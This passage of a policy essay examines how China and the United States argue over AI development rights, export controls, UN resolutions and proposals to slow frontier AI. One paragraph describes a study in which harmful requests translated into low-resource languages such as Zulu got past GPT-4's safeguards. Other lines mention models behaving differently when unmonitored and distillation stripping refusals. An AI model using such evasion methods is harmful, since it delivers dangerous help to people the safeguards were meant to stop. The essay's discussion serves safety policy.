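China and the United States have also both endorsed a text about values. In June 2019 G20 ministers adopted AI principles that call for respect for "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The wording came largely from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. China accepted it without changing what it meant by democracy or what it censored. This is the kind of agreement on an abstract principle that Sunstein described, and it gives engineers no guidance on what a model should say about Xinjiang. A negotiator who wants a usable sentence on alignment would do better to leave out "values" and ask both sides to test whether their models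 behave the same when there are no signs of monitoring.

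## Development, equality and sovereignty: risk as China and many poorer states present it

A text that leaves out values still has to address who may build AI and who must go without it. Chinese diplomats, and many from poorer countries, start with that question. They argue that a country without AI is already in danger, so rich countries must not make themselves safe by shutting others out. The Party makes this argument for China when it says that failing to develop is the greatest threat to *anquan*. Chinese foreign policy extends the argument to the Global South (Africa, Latin America and the developing parts of Asia).

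### The argument and its premises

1. Poverty kills people, and AI could relieve some of it.
2. A country that relies on foreign AI is exposed, because the supplier can cut it off.
3. All states have an equal right to develop and use AI.
4. A safety measure that keeps some states from AI therefore wrongs them.
5. Export controls on AI chips are such a measure, so they are illegitimate.

Poorer countries do need some AI tools, such as those that warn of dangerous weather. In July 2026 Xi promised to let 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that runs on AI. UN agencies have reported disaster death rates nearly six times higher in countries with weak warning systems, though those countries are usually poorer in other ways too. But a warning can't reach a farmer without a phone signal. Producing one doesn't take a frontier model either, so the need for such tools is a weak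 argument against limits on the few most powerful models. Poorer countries also have their own reason to want strict limits, because a virus designed with AI would probably do the most harm where hospitals are worst.

Events in June 2026 support the second premise. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing public access. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. A company in Nairobi that had built a product on Fable would have lost access to the model overnight. Buying from China instead would still leave the company dependent on a foreign supplier. A model that it can download and run itself gives better protection, because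 nobody can take the file back.

### From an equal right to export controls

The third premise, that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", comes from the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the same paragraph, China opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and export controls.

The complaint that export controls violate a right to develop AI needs a further premise about what that right requires of other states. It could mean that they must not stop a country from building AI, or that they must supply what it needs. If the right only forbids interference, a refusal to sell chips does not obviously violate it, just as a right to publish a newspaper doesn't oblige anyone to sell the publisher paper. Export controls would violate a duty to supply, but few governments accept such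 a duty towards a rival. China has its own export control law, and in 2020 it restricted exports of the kind of algorithm that recommends videos on TikTok.

Chinese officials can answer that Washington, besides refusing to sell to China itself, presses Dutch and Taiwanese companies not to sell, which is closer to obstruction. That is a fair complaint, but whether the obstruction is justified depends on how dangerous the chips would be in Chinese hands, which can't be settled by an appeal to equality.

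The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how a right of this kind can work. It recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises exchanges of equipment, but members without nuclear weapons must agree not to build them and must accept inspections. Suppliers still refuse some sales, and developing countries have complained about these refusals for decades. The Chinese initiative asserts the right without a duty to admit inspectors. Its argument would be stronger if it included that duty, because a state that let outsiders test its most capable models could reasonably ask why it still could not buy the chips.

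The argument from sovereignty has a similar gap. China's initiative tells companies to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and opposes using AI to interfere in another state's "social systems and social order". This would protect a small democracy from foreign election propaganda, but also a government that censors its citizens. The principle doesn't help when an AI agent escapes from one country and does damage in another, because the victims would want a say in how the first country supervises its laboratories.

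### What China has proposed since 2023

Xi announced the initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing in October 2023, and China's ambassador sent it to the UN secretary-general within days (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). A fair amount of the text is about danger. Besides constant human control, it calls for risk-based testing and joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals.

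The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) focuses much more on growth. Safety comes tenth among 13 points, after industry, data, energy and public services. The plan still calls for "controllability" but drops the sentence about AI always remaining under human control. Chinese officials were still worried about losing that control, a danger prominent in TC260's framework two months later, but they gave it less space when writing for foreign governments.

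In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for early warning systems and for AI to remain "always under human control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). In the next sentence he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. He also warned against "new historical injustice", a phrase likely to remind listeners from former colonies of how their countries fared in the industrial revolution. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, an average of fewer than ten a year per country.

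The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent body, based in Shanghai, that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The article mentions no inspection powers, budget or start date.

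WAICO also fits awkwardly with China's earlier position. The 2023 initiative supported discussions within the UN on an international institution for AI, and the 2025 plan called the UN the "main channel". But WAICO is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). António Guterres still attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative and says every nation needs a seat at the table.

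In Shenzhen in November, Xi's emphasis varied with his audience. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026), he told company heads that there could be no prosperity without security, but by security he meant peace in the region, and he mentioned AI as a source of growth. The next day, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he told the leaders of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, that the digital economy and AI were "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and asked for wide use of AI. That same day, however, he spoke to Trump about guarding against AI's safety risks.

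### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The development framing produced its clearest agreement in 2024, when China and the United States each backed a UN General Assembly resolution led by the other. The Assembly adopted the American resolution without a vote on 21 March (Mishra, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The text had 123 other sponsors, including China (DW, *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution*, 2024). It was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but its stated purpose was to speed up progress towards the UN's 2030 development goals (*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*, 2024). American diplomats had presented safety as a means to development, much as Chinese diplomats do.

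On 1 July the Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping countries build the skills and equipment to use AI. More than 140 countries, including the United States, sponsored it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two texts complementary.

Each government also accepted language that its rival could use against it. The American resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, which a critic could quote against surveillance in Xinjiang. The Chinese resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which a Chinese diplomat could quote against American chip export controls. Neither joint text is binding, covers military AI or mentions loss of control, so they commit the two governments to very little on catastrophic risk.

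### Geneva, May 2024

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI on 14 May 2024, between the two resolutions. The governments had announced different agendas. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) gave the topic as "the risks of advanced AI systems". Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) also listed global governance and "other issues of respective concern". Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that American officials stressed that Washington's policies would not be up for negotiation.

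| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of safety | To realise AI's benefits, for developing countries too | To keep AI beneficial, safe and fair |
| Global governance | Build consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The UN as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents had agreed |

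The American column comes from Watson's account of the meeting, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and the Chinese one from the foreign ministry text that Geopolitechs published. Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. Both texts describe AI as useful for development, but the governments disagreed over whether Washington could ask for cooperation on safety while limiting China's access to chips. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) points out that a leading role for the UN could also sideline the United States.

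Americans often blame the failure on who attended. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander give a similar account. The Chinese readout complicates this account, because the delegation included the ministries for science and industry, the planning commission and the internet regulator. But Yang Tao, who led it, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so his job was relations with the United States, including on AI.

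Three months later, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. At the same meeting, Wang told Sullivan that the United States should stop suppressing Chinese technology. The second round had not happened when Biden left office in January 2025, and aisafetychina calls what followed a "two year freeze".

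This was partly because an American election and then a trade war intervened, and partly because neither side had much to gain from a repeat. China could not get relief on chips, and the Americans had found little Chinese interest in runaway AI. Singer thinks Washington should still reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the talks. In September 2026 Beijing agreed to a dialogue, although Greer had said that the talks leading up to it excluded chip controls. That suggests either that the demand for equal access had been a bargaining position, or that AI accidents had made talks worth having without equal access.

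Chinese experts still attach conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that China would not accept being "folded passively" into assessments that the United States defines alone, in a passage translated by aisafetychina. She also wants the Global South included. Her complaint has some basis, since China was not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes that a group of governments launched in November 2024, as MacCarthy and Schonander note with regret.

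### Washington's objections

On 24 September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the Trump administration rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He put his trust in "the independence and sovereignty of nations". Chinese diplomats also appeal to sovereignty, but to argue for a larger UN role, on the grounds that each state has an equal voice there.

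The bodies the UN has set up give little support to the fear of central control. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research without telling governments what to do, and the dialogue is for discussion. Yet the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. An American diplomat called the panel a significant overreach, although two of its members are American. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI’s attendance at the Global Dialogue*, 2026).

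The objection is more persuasive as a concern about later effects. Advisory bodies can acquire influence over technical standards, which a company may have to follow to sell abroad. Many UN members censor the internet, so rules that most members like could make censorship look normal. This is a reason for Americans to watch the drafting closely, which an American delegate can do better by taking part.

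The other American objection is that China's proposals are a bid for influence, and they plainly are, at least in part. China hosts WAICO's headquarters and will train officials from countries whose votes it wants. But Washington seeks influence too, and since July 2025 it has had a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. A country that receives flood warnings from MAZU benefits whatever Beijing's motive. It should ask either supplier whether it could later switch to another without losing its data.

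### Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States did not sign. Its vice-president, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned other countries that authoritarian suppliers could get into their information infrastructure. Britain, by contrast, refused to sign because it said the statement did not deal adequately with national security or make clear how global governance would work.

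A year later the United States did sign the declaration of the New Delhi summit of February 2026, which about 90 countries and international organisations endorsed, including Britain and China. Kratsios again rejected global governance at the summit, but he had little to object to in the declaration. It is about access to AI, skills and economic growth, and although it calls for secure and trustworthy AI, it relies on voluntary measures and expressly respects national sovereignty. Trump had also announced a trade deal with India earlier that month, and refusing to sign would have embarrassed the host.

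### Positions that are not China's

India shares China's concern with access but does not follow its lead. The Indian government rents out subsidised processors to researchers and start-ups, and in its AI guidelines of November 2025 it prefers "innovation over restraint". During the New Delhi summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and minerals, which Beijing could easily regard as one of the "exclusive groups" it opposes. Neither Xinhua nor China Economic Review names India among WAICO's founders, though neither gives a full list.

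African governments had their own plans before WAICO existed. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists an African Union strategy from July 2024 and a declaration from a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025. The declaration proposed a $60 billion fund for computing power, training and local companies, far more than China has offered. WAICO's ten African founders make up less than a fifth of the African Union's members. Most of the others have no obvious reason to choose between Chinese and American suppliers while both compete for their business.

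Russia is more concerned about dependence on Western AI than about poverty. In 2023 Vladimir Putin called a Western monopoly on AI unacceptable and complained that Western models ignored Russian culture. Russia is also under heavy sanctions, so a rule against "unilateral coercive measures" would help it directly.

The European Union supports the UN panel and signed in both Paris and New Delhi. It also wants to rely less on American and Chinese technology, a goal it calls technological sovereignty. But European law gives rights to people, while China's initiative stresses the equality of states. Giving governments an equal right to develop AI does little to protect citizens whose own government uses it to watch them.

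### Did broad texts win signatures by leaving out catastrophe?

| Text | Supporters | Most serious danger named |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with China and the United States | "Catastrophic" harm |
| UN resolutions, March and July 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Misuse and unsafe systems, in general terms |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States | General safety and trust |
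| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, with both | General security and trust |

The number of supporters is a poor measure of how wording affects agreement because the summits differed in size, though the texts with more supporters do mention milder dangers. Britain invited only a small group of countries to Bletchley, and all that attended signed. More than 100 countries took part in Paris, where neither the United States nor Britain signed a much milder text. China's decision not to sign the more explicit Seoul statement is better evidence that strong language discourages countries from signing. For the Trump administration, a role for international bodies seems to have mattered more than any description of danger.

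A single text can also address both catastrophic risk and development. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm and called for helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Later summit hosts mostly kept the promise of help and toned down the warning, perhaps because ministers from poorer countries could present the promise to voters at home.

Testing models in more languages is a practical way to join safety and development again. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 refused nearly all of the requests in English, but for 79 per cent of them at least one translation got past its safeguards. Someone seeking help with a weapon could have used the same method from anywhere, so testers who speak Zulu would have made the model safer for people in New York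 and Beijing too. At the New Delhi summit, several AI companies promised to improve their testing in more languages. If a safety text provided funding for such testers in Africa and Asia, poorer states would gain work, skills and a share in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

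## Competition, and the argument for slowing down

A leading country could pay for testers who speak Zulu at very little cost, but it could lose its lead if it slowed down its own AI companies. Some Americans say Washington should refuse to slow down because restraint would let China win, and their Chinese counterparts say Beijing should refuse because restraint would keep China behind.

### The American argument against restraint

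Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, put the American conclusion in his title and sided with Trump. The reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. The country that leads in AI gains a lasting advantage.
2. China will not hold back.
3. Nobody can check whether China is holding back.
4. Slowing down therefore hands China the lead.

In May 2026 Anthropic defended the first premise at length in a policy paper that describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States and its allies have a commanding lead. In the other, China has matched or overtaken them, authoritarian governments shape the rules, and the best models automate repression. Anthropic urges Americans to stop making it easier for the Communist Party to catch up.

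A lead might last because AI now does part of the work of improving AI, so the company with the best model could build a better one sooner and widen the gap. So far, though, a huge advantage in hardware has not produced a comparable one in models. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an estimate from Anthropic's paper that Huawei will reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier. Anthropic says they keep up by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and copying what American models produce. If that is right, the lead will last only if Washington stops leaks it has been trying to stop for years, and even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, a far better guarded secret, lasted only four years.

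In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions seven of the paper's assumptions, starting with the claim that the next two years will decide the competition. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Ding asks why the date has moved to 2028. The delay is short, and AI has progressed very fast since that forecast.

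Ding's historical work is a more serious challenge. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that countries gained power from earlier technologies mainly by spreading them through the whole economy, rather than by inventing them first. If AI follows that pattern, a country could slow down its most dangerous models and still get most of the benefit by training engineers and equipping factories. AI that improves itself might break the pattern.

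The premise also assumes that a Chinese lead would endanger others. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Amodei, objects that autocracy is an internal characteristic of a country, and that the country should be judged by whether it is aggressive. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't remove the worry, since China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A Chinese analyst who applied the same test to the United States would also find reason to worry, because the United States has fought many wars.

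Beijing's record partly supports the second premise. Its latest AI safety framework puts innovation first. But the government has held products back for reasons it cared about. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the public until the government approved it at the end of August.

Beijing has also accepted slower progress for the sake of independence. In May 2026 Asia Times reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none because Beijing was urging companies to prefer domestic chips. In November Bessent still saw a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne. If Beijing cared only about this year's progress, it would have let its companies buy the chips. An American sceptic can fairly answer that neither case involved slowing a frontier model because it might be dangerous.

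The third premise concerns verifying restraint, which is difficult but not hopeless. Training a frontier model usually takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. A government could hardly hide all of that. But an inspector would need access to learn what the chips were computing, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer chips.

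Past arms agreements have a mixed record on verification. Under their missile agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's launchers by satellite. The same year, both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to build an enormous secret germ weapons programme.

Even if all three premises hold, a side that slows down loses its lead only if it does so alone and for longer than its lead.

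### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei complained that AI's opportunities were driving political decisions even though the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast. But he also wrote that not building the technology might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and he named a Chinese lead as a grave danger.

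Amodei explained the plan the next day in a CBS interview, which Long Yue summarised for Chinese readers in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* ("Anthropic's CEO on slowing AI development"). First, outside evaluators would work inside the companies and watch models throughout training and use. They could say what pace they could keep up with, which would help to set a speed limit. Next, several companies would agree on standards for releasing models, and perhaps on how often to release them. Amodei wants the government to take part in those talks. Companies that agreed privately to delay their products might also break American competition law. None of the steps Long reports involves a Chinese company.

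The plan is consistent if the United States is far enough ahead to use part of its lead for safety. Anthropic has long wanted chip controls to protect that lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Denying China chips would give American companies time to be careful. An official in Beijing could equally describe this as a plan for Americans to set both countries' pace.

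The translated title made the essay sound more drastic. Long gives it as *Women bixu wei qianyan AI cai shache* (我们必须为前沿AI踩刹车), "We must step on the brakes for frontier AI". Braking can suggest coming to a stop, whereas pacing suggests keeping to a sustainable speed. In the text below the headline, Amodei said that he did not want to shut everything down.

### The Chinese argument against limits

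The Chinese counterpart has a similar structure:

1. A leading power calls for limits once it is ahead.
2. American chip controls show that Washington's purpose is to hold China back.
3. Accepting limits would therefore make the gap permanent.

Chinese officials made this argument about US-China relations as a whole before they applied it to AI. In March 2023 Qin Gang, then foreign minister, said that what Washington called competition was really containment and locked the two countries in a zero-sum game. He took American talk of "guardrails" to mean that China should not respond when attacked. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China still sees the American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in AI, because Washington hopes to widen the gap with China.

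Some officials have also called racing dangerous. At Davos in January 2025, the Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned that disorderly competition over AI would become a "grey rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. A rival could cite that warning in support of joint restraint, although Ding was mainly arguing for governance through the United Nations.

History partly supports the first premise. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except underground ones. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud and exploded its first bomb the next year. It signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, two months after its last one. The premise fits American policy on AI much less well, because the US government is not asking for limits on development. The people asking for limits are mostly scientists, AI workers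 and company heads, and some of the scientists are Chinese.

The second premise is right about the controls. In September 2022, three weeks before Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips, Jake Sullivan said that in such technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". But that tells us little about why people warn of AI's dangers. Trump restricts chips and mocks the warnings, and many of the scientists who issue them have no part in chip policy. Anthropic complicates the picture because it both warns of the dangers and supports chip controls.

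Whether limits would make the gap permanent depends on the kind of limit. If both countries promised to add no more computing power, the gap in hardware would stay roughly where it was. If instead nobody could train a model beyond a certain level of ability until outside experts had judged it safe, the leader would reach that ceiling first and have to wait, and the other side could catch up.

Americans who call a slowdown a gift to China are thinking of something like the ceiling, while Chinese officials who fear a permanent gap are thinking of the freeze. They cannot both be right about the same limit, but if negotiators specified the limit, they could at least find out which side would lose from it.

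### Chips, distillation and the talks on risk

After leaving Beijing in May, Trump confirmed that the talks had covered both AI guardrails and the H200 chip, according to The Next Web. Beijing wanted Washington to roll back its export controls altogether, Asia Times reported. By September, American negotiators were keeping chip controls out of the talks that covered AI. The summit that month extended the trade truce by only two months and appeared to leave technology restrictions for a later round, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

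Distillation caused a separate quarrel. In distillation, a company trains a model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. Lim and Kok report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were among the six, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the accusation "groundless". Bessent and He Lifeng still discussed AI in New York 12 days later.

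On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls. The new rule covers advanced American chips at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and aims to stop Chinese companies from using computing power there, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). An alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive had given China hawks in Congress a new reason to demand stricter controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting, with a brief hug at the airport, that did not resolve the dispute over chips.

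Both governments gain from keeping AI safety separate from chips. If Beijing could trade safety measures for chips, it would have a reason to withhold measures it wanted anyway, and American officials would have to persuade Congress that a safety agreement was not a concession. Bessent drew a similar distinction the day after the Shenzhen meeting, when he told CNBC that keeping humans involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Chen told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that easy results could build trust.

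The separation is hard to maintain because a distilled model may acquire a stronger model's abilities without its refusals. An American negotiator could reasonably call that a safety problem, but a Chinese negotiator would take it as another accusation of theft. Chips also matter for checking any limit on training. The US government knows who bought a chip under licence but knows much less about the chips Huawei makes and sells in China, so controls that push China towards its own chips make a future agreement harder to verify.

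The controls may also have given Beijing a reason to talk. An analyst in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Beijing fears American companies will develop powerful cyber technologies, restrict Chinese access to them and leave Chinese networks exposed. A government that cannot get such tools has more need for rules on how others use them. The analyst expects China to push hard on AI agents at the same time, as a chance to leap ahead.

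### What Trump means by guardrails

Trump has gone back and forth in public on AI guardrails. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he warned against slowing down but did not oppose some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). A day later he said that he himself would be a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). By 9 November he was open to guardrails again (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*).

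On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", and that the United States would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. He also called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. But within a day he told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails".

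The two remarks are compatible if the minimum is low enough. The company audits in the White House accord might qualify as such a minimum, since Trump has already praised them. BigGo Finance, which compiles other outlets' reports, goes further, reporting that the two leaders agreed to "establish" minimum guardrails, but the interview passage it quotes is only an opinion that guardrails are good. Xinhua's readout mentions no agreement on guardrails, and a Chinese diplomat who remembers Qin's complaint might prefer to avoid the word "guardrails".

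### Calls to stop that people in both countries signed

The best-known calls for restraint came from outside government. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yi Zeng signed the letter, but laboratories continued to train larger models.

Instead of a pause, the same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, of October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, in the older sense of AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. It would limit how capable AI could become, so a country that was behind could sign and still catch up to that limit, without accepting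 a permanent gap.

The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who is now at Tsinghua. They signed alongside Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Yao has some standing in Beijing because Xi had praised his work in a public letter the year before. His signature suggests that a prominent scientist could support a ban without falling out of favour, though it does not make the ban official policy.

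Neither government adopted the proposal. The Trump administration had already made AI dominance its goal. Ten days after the statement came out, Xi promoted his plan for WAICO to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea.

The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 came more from Americans and from people closer to the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

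Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Long reports that offenders would face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty". Amodei rejected a complete ban because it would give up the medical benefits. Opponents can also object that an American law would not bind laboratories in China.

### Has "we would both lose" moved a government?

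The reply to both arguments against restraint is that nobody wins a race that ends in catastrophe. Whether this persuades a government depends partly on how likely it thinks catastrophe is and partly on what it expects its rival to do.

Suppose a government values winning the race at 10 points, a draw at 5, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at minus 100. Racing brings catastrophe with probability *q*, and joint restraint avoids it. If the rival holds back, a government gets 5 points by holding back too. If it races instead, it gets an average of 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is more than 5 only if *q* is below about 4.5 per cent. A government that put the danger at 20 per cent would therefore want joint restraint.

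But if it expects the rival to race anyway, and the danger is the same with one racer as with two, it does better by racing. Holding back would give up the draw without reducing the danger. Holding back would make sense only if a second racer raised the danger, in this case from 20 per cent to about 24 per cent.

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains why warnings alone achieve so little. Even a government that fully believes the warnings needs a way to check what its rival is doing.

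The appeal to shared loss has worked before. In Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles, with inspectors to verify compliance. Neither doubted what the weapons could do. Trump rejects the forecast of an AI catastrophe, so for him *q* is close to zero and the appeal is unlikely to persuade him. Xi takes the danger more seriously in public, but his government has never offered to slow down.

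Analysts told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that AI is a shared risk, but one overshadowed by competition. Shared danger probably helped to produce the dialogue and the incident channel, neither of which requires either side to slow down. A joint slowdown has not reached even the "shared words" level of the five-level scale, because no official text from either government proposes one. Fear of losing has reached the "changed behaviour" level, but the change has been away from a joint slowdown. Washington has given up chip sales to keep China behind, and Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying chips they could have used.

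## Track II dialogues: how an argument gets from experts to officials

Neither China nor the United States has proposed a joint slowdown, but Chinese and Western scientists have signed texts that could require one. In March 2024 the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu was among those who declared that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval. He could sign this statement at an unofficial meeting because it committed no government to anything. For it to have any effect, someone had to take it to officials who could find a use for it.

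### How an unofficial meeting works

A research institute in each country usually organises the talks, and a foundation pays for them. The organisers need people who understand the technology and people who have access to officials, and few people have both qualifications. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has therefore brought AI specialists together with Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

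Participants keep the talks private so that they can speak frankly about failure. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams held three rounds of talks over 15 months before Fu and Allen (2020) disclosed what they had discussed, in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. An American participant in a separate series of talks recalled a Chinese official asking for a "75% safety level" in weapons. When the Americans objected to a 25 per cent risk of an accident, the official asked whether that meant "one dead American". He may have been joking, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), but in an official meeting the remark could have ended the talks.

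Governments also benefit from the privacy. R. David Edelman, a former American official on the Brookings team, said in the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability". They can take up an idea that works and disown one that causes trouble.

Exchanging written memos exposes misunderstandings that go unnoticed in conversation. Before the early Brookings-Tsinghua rounds, the two teams exchanged memos, including some on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these were among the most useful. If each side believes that the other doesn't understand these faults and will rush out unsafe weapons, each has a reason to cut corners too. They have less reason to do so when a Chinese memo lists the same faults as an American one.

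A joint text in two languages takes longer. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who attended the other series, told DefenseScoop that the Americans would write "system" where the Chinese wrote something that translated as "platform". The two versions of a finished text can still differ slightly. In the English version of the March 2024 statement, humanity "needs to coordinate", as it did in the Cold War, while the Chinese version uses *hezuo* (合作), which means "cooperate". Rivals can coordinate by each adjusting its own conduct, whereas *hezuo* suggests working together.

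Participants then have to take the argument to their governments. Shanahan's team met Pentagon officials before a round of talks in Thailand in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards. One member said the usual method was a debrief "over a beer" with old colleagues. He hoped the same happened on the Chinese side, but evidently didn't know. Chinese scholars more often report in writing, through their institute, to a ministry or a Party body, and foreigners seldom learn who read the report.

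### The Cold War precedent

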